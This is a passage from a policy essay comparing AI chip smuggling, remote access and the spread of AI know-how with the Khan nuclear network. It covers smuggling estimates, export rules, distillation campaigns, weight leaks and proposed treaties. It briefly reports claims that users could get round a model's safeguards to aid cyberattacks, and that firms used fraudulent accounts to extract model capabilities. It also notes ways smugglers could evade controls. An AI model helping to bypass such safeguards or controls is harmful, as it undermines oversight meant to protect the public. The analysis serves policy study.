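If the allegations are true, Super Micro's own employees helped the buyer get around the company's checks. The manager of the Swindon inverter factory, by contrast, reported a suspicious order. BIS put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before the indictment made the case public.

### Through Southeast Asia

Once the chips are abroad, smugglers can move them through countries with a large legitimate electronics trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of ten H100s.

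C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Government documents openly name some of the goods. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for a medical AI system at Peking University that includes an Nvidia network switch. The United States also restricts exports of the switch because it lets many chips work together.

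Customs statistics suggest a much larger trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The figures could differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, but the gap is large. Chinese importers also have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, because selling the controlled chips is not illegal in China.

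A Chinese buyer can hide behind a company it owns in Southeast Asia, even if the chips never leave the region. The American rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so an exporter has to find out who ultimately owns the customer. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that press reports describe as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

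Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. Nvidia took inventory at the company's sites and found equipment containing about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or at another site. Megaspeed says it takes its duty to comply with American export controls "extremely seriously". Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the company is not on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has faced criticism for this.

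Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and another with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. According to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*, the New York Times reported that US intelligence suspects the former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the newspaper's reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). The resignation is not evidence of where Megaspeed's chips went, and Nvidia had said a few days earlier that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets.

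### How many chips got through

The known cases differ greatly in size and in the strength of the evidence.

| Case | Status | Chips or servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Guilty plea | 1,776 H100s |
| Janford Realtor | Indictment, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two later exports stopped |
| Super Micro employees | Indictment | Servers worth $2.5 billion diverted, $510 million of them explicitly said to have reached China |
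| Megaspeed | Press reports | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for |

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips to China with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a median estimate of 660,000. It counts a B200 as about two and a half H100s and an A100 as a little less than a third of one. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

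The researchers made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they added up publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out known failures, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for allegations that might be false or overstated, then increased it for undetected smuggling. They assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so they drew on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The first estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

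The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China. The researchers multiplied the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then allowed for chips that buyers obtained in other ways. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI's final range is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only to the extent that their errors are independent, and several of the same brokers appear in both. Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of cases. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, a possibility the researchers do allow for, the total would fall by about 40 percent.

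An earlier study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s (CNAS 2025), though sellers may exaggerate their stock or list the same chips twice. Epoch AI's similar results are only weak confirmation, because its grey-market estimate uses the think tank's method. The Malaysian customs gap is a more useful check. If all $3.2 billion of unexplained imports were AI servers, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price implied by the Super Micro case.

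C4ADS's $13.4 million would buy about 540 H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by two of the cases on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's lowest figure is more than 500 times that. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records identify a restricted chip, which a careful smuggler would avoid, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Its total is therefore a minimum for a few routes, while Epoch AI's is an estimate of the whole trade, including undetected shipments.

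Nvidia has disputed claims of large-scale smuggling. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months, though it found no evidence that Nvidia was involved or knew of the sales. Nvidia told the newspaper there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer. It had earlier dismissed a smuggling warning from Anthropic, an American AI developer, as "tall tales".

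Nvidia also argued that building a data centre from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because the company provides service only for authorised products. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* quotes this argument but also reports that a Chinese company and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million worth of racks containing B200s, at $489,000 per rack. Smuggled chips are surely less valuable without Nvidia's support, but buyers evidently thought they were worth the price. Nvidia's flat denial is also hard to reconcile with Hao Global's guilty plea. Huang argued more broadly that the United States would benefit if Nvidia could sell more chips in China. Those sales would presumably also reduce demand for smuggled chips.

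### Dubai's methods with different goods

Chip smugglers have allegedly used front companies and false papers, and shipped goods through places where a few more containers attract no attention. B.S.A. Tahir used similar methods to send centrifuge parts to Libya through Dubai.

AI servers should be easier to catch than centrifuge parts. Tahir's Malaysian factory made loose aluminium parts that even nuclear experts could not identify from photographs, whereas a customs officer who opens a box containing an AI server can look up the model. But a finished server is also easier for the buyer to use, because it needs no workshop or manual to make it work. Libya had a large share of its centrifuge parts but could not enrich uranium because it lacked rotors. A Chinese company that loses a fifth of its smuggled chips can still use the rest.

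AI chips also come from very few companies, and Nvidia could count the servers at Megaspeed's sites. No manufacturer could have counted the Khan network's finished centrifuges, because the network spread its orders across thirteen countries. Nvidia also requires inspections of some large orders. A broker who called himself William told reporters that his $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled, so the inspection apparently did not stop the deal.

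Smugglers also benefit from the size of the legal market. A private company had no ordinary reason to order thousands of centrifuge casings, so Tahir needed a cover story. Thousands of companies now have good reasons to buy AI chips, so a front company can describe the goods truthfully, give a plausible use for them, and lie only about who the customer is.

### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them, an option Khan's customers had no equivalent of. With remote access, a customer in China sends data and instructions over the internet to chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Since 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented capacity to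 Chinese customers. Epoch AI leaves this computing power out of its smuggling estimate because renting it was generally legal.

According to Singh, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips instead of smuggling them.

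### The rule of November 2026

A US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

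To curb smuggling, the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely than usual to be diverted. Exporters that file monthly reports don't need a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher export rules. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would help officials notice if the imported chips were not running.

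The United Arab Emirates, once the hub of Khan's network, gets easier terms. Exports there need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). When an application is needed, BIS will presume approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule adds five countries but not India, which is on the routes that C4ADS traced, so smugglers could send more chips through India.

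The other part covers remote access to data centres anywhere in the world, including those run by American companies. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips involved.

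TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore equal to 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750 H100s or H200s, since the two chips have the same processing speed. With B200s, the threshold would be about 300 chips.

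That limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export in a small order without a licence. The Biden administration published that worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but nobody ever enforced it. The new rule formally abolishes the scheme, along with its licence requirement for model weights.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. A Chinese company could still try renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it might be good enough for running a finished model. The rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company. It exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial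 recommendation systems, such as product suggestions in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

Exporters have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns or controls them. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. This is stricter than accepting an end-user certificate, because failing to provide information now counts against the buyer. But a data centre can still pass the check if it lies convincingly or if a Chinese customer has deceived it. Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose.

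BIS may also lack the legal power to enforce the whole rule. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law covers everything in it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it restrict access through cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS has framed the control partly as a limit on how companies use exported chips, which may be easier to defend. If a data centre switches a chip to a prohibited use, BIS treats the switch as a new transfer that needs a licence. BIS also says its older rules already required a licence for a Chinese company to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely.

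### Tracking the chips

C4ADS recommends checking on buyers after the sale, which is slow if inspectors have to visit every data centre. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed that advanced chips be fitted before export with a way to verify their location. One way is for a trusted server to send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. If a chip that was supposed to be in Malaysia had gone to Shanghai, the signal's round trip from a server in Singapore would take at least about 25 milliseconds.

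Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so someone would need to inspect the chip after a late reply before accusing its owner of smuggling. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since a smuggler who copied the key could have another device answer from the right place. The method might have shown early on whether Megaspeed's missing chips were still in Malaysia, but it could not have shown who was renting the others.

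## How AI know-how reaches outsiders

A company that gets restricted chips still has to know how to train a good model on them. Khan's customers similarly needed designs, suppliers and experienced people as well as hardware. AI know-how reaches outsiders through five channels, some of which leave the recipient with much more work than others.

| Channel | What moves | What the recipient still needs | Main controls in late 2026 |
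|---|---|---|---|
| Copied model weights | A finished model, as a file | Chips to run it | Company security and laws against theft |
| Distillation | A model's answers | Its own model, chips and a training team | Terms of service and account bans |
| People who change employers | Skill, and sometimes stolen files | Chips, money and colleagues | Trade-secret law |
| Open publication | Methods, and often weights | Chips, and a training team to use the methods | Almost none |
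| Chip-making skill | Experience of building the machines that make chips | Precision parts and years of testing | Export licences for machines, and some limits on people |

### Copied weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file, some accompanying code and suitable chips can run the model at once, without knowing how its developer trained it. Libya, by contrast, had full sets of centrifuge drawings but never enriched any uranium. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each can hold a working copy. At $25,000 per chip, the 16 chips would cost $400,000, though serving millions of users would take far more of them.

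The best-known leaks came from people who had permission to use the files. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was the best of its time, so the leaks are good evidence of how fast a file spreads but weak evidence that spies can steal a well-guarded frontier model.

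Stolen weights also lose value faster than a centrifuge design. Khan translated documents on the German G-2 in 1974, and Libya was still ordering machines based on it after 2000. An AI model can fall behind newer ones within a year, so a thief would need to steal again or have engineers who could improve the copy.

### The licence rule that nobody enforced

The United States briefly had an export control specifically for AI model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to any country. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, which BIS believed no model had yet reached. The control also covered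 weights that foreign companies produced with certain American chips.

The American control exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published model. A foreign company could therefore have loosened the control by publishing a larger one.

The November 2026 rule formally removed this unenforced control, according to Holland & Knight. The removal probably made little difference to theft, because thieves don't apply for export licences. It matters more to American companies that want to put their model weights in data centres abroad.

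No new licence requirement specifically for model weights has replaced the earlier one, but the government can still regulate some transfers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the new rule's licence requirement for data-centre chips can also cover a centre that supplies models to Chinese companies. That requirement applies to the chips, so it would not stop someone from copying model weights from a server in California.

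BIS can also tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without one. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher's warning that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

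Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The weights had stayed in the United States, and foreign customers only sent questions and received answers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the order departed from BIS's own advice on remote access, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

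### Distillation through a public service

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who secretly distill another company's models, using accounts opened under false pretences.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

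In September Anthropic accused seven companies of secretly using Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total for the February campaigns. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Alibaba allegedly used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen model. The exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts and averaged roughly 43,000 per account, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the February campaigns. Such heavy use should have been easier to notice, but Anthropic's figures cover three months of it.

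Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some customers' questions to Claude and showed its answers to those customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model. Some exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

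These accusations come from a competitor, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them, but they have some support from the American government. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically mining American models since 2024. Five of the six were also on Anthropic's list. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them, so their confirmation may not be fully independent.

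It is harder to say how much the Chinese companies gained. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that some experts doubt distillation alone explains how fast their models have improved. In February Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which seems too few to account for much of a model's ability. By July it attributed more than 12 million in two weeks to DeepSeek, but some of these may have been ordinary customers' questions that were of little use for training. A company also needs a capable model of its own and chips to train it on before it can learn much from Claude's answers.

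The companies that sell access to models do most of the enforcement. Anthropic says it blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. It also says Zhipu, another of the accused companies, tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities but found its defences too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If so, a company can protect its newest model with better defences and still leak capabilities through an older one.

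Checking customers is as awkward for AI companies as it is for exporters. Many of Moonshot's alleged accounts were in Singapore and Japan, and a false account hides the real user much as a false end-user certificate does. In March Anthropic secretly began looking for signs of Chinese users, such as time zones and links to Chinese AI companies. It withdrew these checks after a researcher discovered them and critics objected to the surveillance.

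### People who change employers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the closest AI equivalent of Khan at FDO. A San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, the Justice Department announced in January 2026. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

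Prosecutors won a conviction against Ding within two years of his arrest, whereas the Dutch never secured a lasting conviction of Khan. The verdict established that Ding stole the material, but it did not show whether anyone in China built anything with it. The effects of Khan's theft are easier to assess because inspectors later saw machines based on the designs.

The law can punish someone who takes files, but it does much less to control what people remember. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, which is why Lutnick's order at first applied to Anthropic's own staff. If a company loses its foreign researchers this way, they might go to the competitors that the government is worried about.

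After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and other countries paid for civilian research so that nuclear weapons scientists would have less reason to sell their skills. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, contrasts this with the killing of at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, which did not remove what they had taught others. The Soviet scientists needed work, but AI researchers already have well-paid offers, so a government would find it harder to influence them by offering jobs.

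### Open publication

AI developers have chosen to make much of their know-how public. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's leading language models, in 2017. Khan's laboratory also published papers on centrifuges, but it kept its detailed manuals for customers. AI companies that publish a model's weights, by contrast, give away the working model itself.

A company that publishes an AI model cannot control how others use it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to take the model back. Meta dismissed the importance of a single, outdated model. That was a fair point about this model, but it would be less reassuring about a current one.

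Open models may be only a few months behind closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models matched closed models' scores on an index of many benchmarks about three months later, on average. In January 2026 it used the same index and found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Many of the best open models were Chinese by then, so the difference between the two averages shows how much the estimated lag depends on the models and period chosen. Benchmarks may also overstate what a distilled model can do outside the tests.

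Both measurements predate Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which observers saw as a major step towards closing the gap, according to Singh. American policymakers have since discussed restricting Chinese AI models, which many small and medium-sized American businesses use because they are cheap. Restricting these models in the United States would not stop American know-how from leaving the country.

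American law gives the government little control over the release of model weights. The 2025 weights rule exempted published models, and courts might treat a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include the constitutional protections either way. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. That is probably right about published models, but less convincing about closed ones, because their owners can still refuse to serve a customer.

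### Chip-making skill

A country that could make its own advanced chips would not need to smuggle them. China's main obstacle to making them is lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China.

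Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The prototype, finished early that year, could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so the timetable is uncertain. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chip production.

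This channel most resembles Khan's. The engineers know the final design, which approaches failed, and which companies make the difficult parts. A supplier list is of little use for buying AI chips, because everyone knows Nvidia's name, but it is valuable for building a lithography machine, which needs mirrors and other components that few companies can make. According to Reuters, the project also obtained parts from older ASML machines on second-hand markets and used intermediaries to hide the buyer.

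Export controls are more useful here because skill has to be combined with physical goods. A licensing officer can block the export of a mirror even after the engineer who knows how to install it has left. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a licence to help China make the most advanced chips, but that rule does not apply to a Dutch or Chinese engineer.

China can make progress without matching ASML. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, in a project due in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for most of their training.

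### What remains tacit in training a model

Centrifuge engineers learned a great deal by watching machines break, and AI engineers similarly learn from failures in large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Meta still kept the system doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. A newcomer can read about these failures but would have to build much of the same software and experience to handle them. The files Ding stole concerned this kind of work, which suggests that some of the knowledge can be written down. How to choose training data and decide which small experiments are worth repeating at full scale may be harder to document.

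The speed of imitation suggests that none of this holds a strong team back for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length, without publishing its full method. Four months later DeepSeek released a model with similar scores on several tests, along with its weights and a description of the training. Pakistan, by comparison, took six years to get from its first enriched uranium to a fully working plant. But DeepSeek already had skilled engineers and thousands of chips, and it may have learned something from American models' answers.

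A model's answers could also make up for some of the experience a recipient lacks. Iran's engineers took their technical questions to Khan's middlemen. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure, research model designs and collect training data. If that is true, a company can get technical advice from the same product it is copying. Anthropic's account does not establish how good the advice was or whether Alibaba's engineers needed it.

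The evidence about tacit knowledge is weaker for AI than for nuclear technology, mainly because AI has no case like Libya, where inspectors could see what the country had received and how little its engineers had managed to do with it. Nobody has a comparable record of a country with plenty of chips and published methods but few experienced AI engineers. China's success is a poor guide to what such a country could do, because China has many good engineers. A shortage of experienced engineers might matter a great deal for training a new model, but it would matter much less for running copied weights, because the original developer has already done the difficult work.

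## Proposals for an AI supplier group and the case against the comparison

American chip controls work only if officials can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and keep barred companies from renting computing power elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves don't give officials any of these abilities. To fill this gap, several researchers have proposed international arrangements that borrow heavily from the nuclear rules.

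### Three proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that a new international AI agency had found to be regulating AI properly.

A stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it.

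*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says governments should treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent but doesn't propose a similar formal group.

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, then countries that meet the standard | The United States and China lead, and every country may join | Each government acts separately, and Washington encourages Beijing to do the same |
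| What they control | The most advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Chips, chip-making equipment, large training runs and some research | Chips, model weights and access to dangerous capabilities |
| How they treat outsiders | No large chip purchases until they comply | Chip sales normally refused, with sanctions or disruption of dangerous projects if necessary | Chips kept from terrorists and "small pariah states", and rival powers deterred by the threat of sabotage |
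| How they detect diversion | A chip registry, random audits and later security features in the chips | Registers, inspectors, intelligence and whistleblowers | Records of resale, site visits, cameras and chips that report their location |

The MIRI draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic speed need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use for prohibited training. The drafters acknowledged in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

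### How the plans would handle the nuclear failures

France joined the suppliers' talks in 1975 only after winning a consensus rule and an exemption for contracts its companies had already signed. Members of a chip group could have more bargaining power than France had. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Either government could cripple Belfield's agreement by leaving it, and could therefore demand concessions in return for staying.

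Scher and colleagues make their concession at the start by giving the United States and China a veto each. They suggest that Taiwan could take part without signing, much as it accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT. Their draft has no equivalent of France's exemption for old contracts, because members would have to find and declare their existing clusters within 120 days. Belfield focuses on new sales because he expects older chips to go out of date quickly. That seems optimistic, given that smugglers were allegedly still sending the A100, a chip from 2020, to China in January 2025.

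Turkey and South Africa belonged to the NSG while workshops there made equipment for Libya. Under Belfield's plan, auditors would check the chip registry at random, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it, which would give companies a reason to investigate their customers. Scher and colleagues rely less on the host government, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored training run in person. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a weaker design, in which an international council would set limits on chip sales but national agencies would handle licensing and enforcement. A careless agency could undermine this system, as it could the NSG.

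Ordinary workshops outside supplier controls are a much smaller problem for AI chips than for centrifuges. Khan's network could order centrifuge parts from an ordinary engineering firm outside the NSG, such as SCOPE in Malaysia. A firm like SCOPE cannot make an advanced chip from a smuggler's drawings. According to Scher and colleagues, probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process used for most AI chips.

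Transit is harder to control, as the network's shipments through Dubai showed. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company in Singapore that buys chips legally and sends them on to China. Inspectors would visit such buyers, and cameras would show whether the chips were still there. The MIRI draft requires two weeks' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips, even within a country.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose updating the software built into chips so that the chips can detect their location and shut down in the wrong country. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could rely on this yet, because owners could refuse the update. They cite an estimate that monitoring features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

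Belfield's registry could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. But a front company that secretly resold a chip would not report the sale, so the registry might show the chip's last reported owner but not where the chip went. Even so, the registry would have made someone answerable for Megaspeed's missing chips.

Dutch authorities were suspicious enough of Khan in 1975 to move him to other work, but Western governments did not break up his network until after 2003. None of the three plans solves this problem of delay. They would produce more warnings, but governments would still have to act on them against allies and important customers. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their chip imports, and the main penalty he proposes is to stop selling them chips. The American rule of November 2026 instead favours exports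 to the Emirates.

The MIRI draft puts a council of the United States and China in charge of approving "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself, though each would keep its own intelligence services. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against countries outside the treaty, so a member could ignore a warning.

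Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects and would do so before a rival gained a decisive lead. Sabotage lets each government act without waiting for the others, but it makes a false warning much more dangerous. It also gives governments little help with a smuggler whose chips are spread over several small sites.

### A commercial technology that anyone can copy

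Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that controlling fissile material physically prevents countries from building a bomb, whereas AI is general-purpose software that companies increasingly design for mass use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists dual use as a similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, but says only AI is general-purpose.

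Belfield replies that his agreement would leave nearly all computing unaffected. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The MIRI limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also affect few individuals.

This answers the worry about phones and home computers, but not the one about business, because the MIRI treaty would put inspectors in commercial data centres worldwide. AI chips have so many legitimate buyers that they are more like dual-use machine tools than enriched uranium. Nuclear suppliers did control machine tools, though not very well, so the objection is a better reason to expect leakage than to have no controls.

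The ease of copying software is a more serious problem. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts technical knowledge, which people can copy and share indefinitely, with the scarce raw materials that nuclear technology requires. It adds that AI companies want to make their models widely available because they need revenue. The contrast is slightly overstated, because Khan's designs were also easy to copy, though Libya could not copy the machinery.

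Defenders of chip controls make a similar distinction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible rules, someone using AI to automate research banned by a treaty would need both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips. The argument is strong for large projects, which need many chips, but weaker for a single dangerous use. Sixteen H100s can run a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2, and a cluster of that size would be just small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft.

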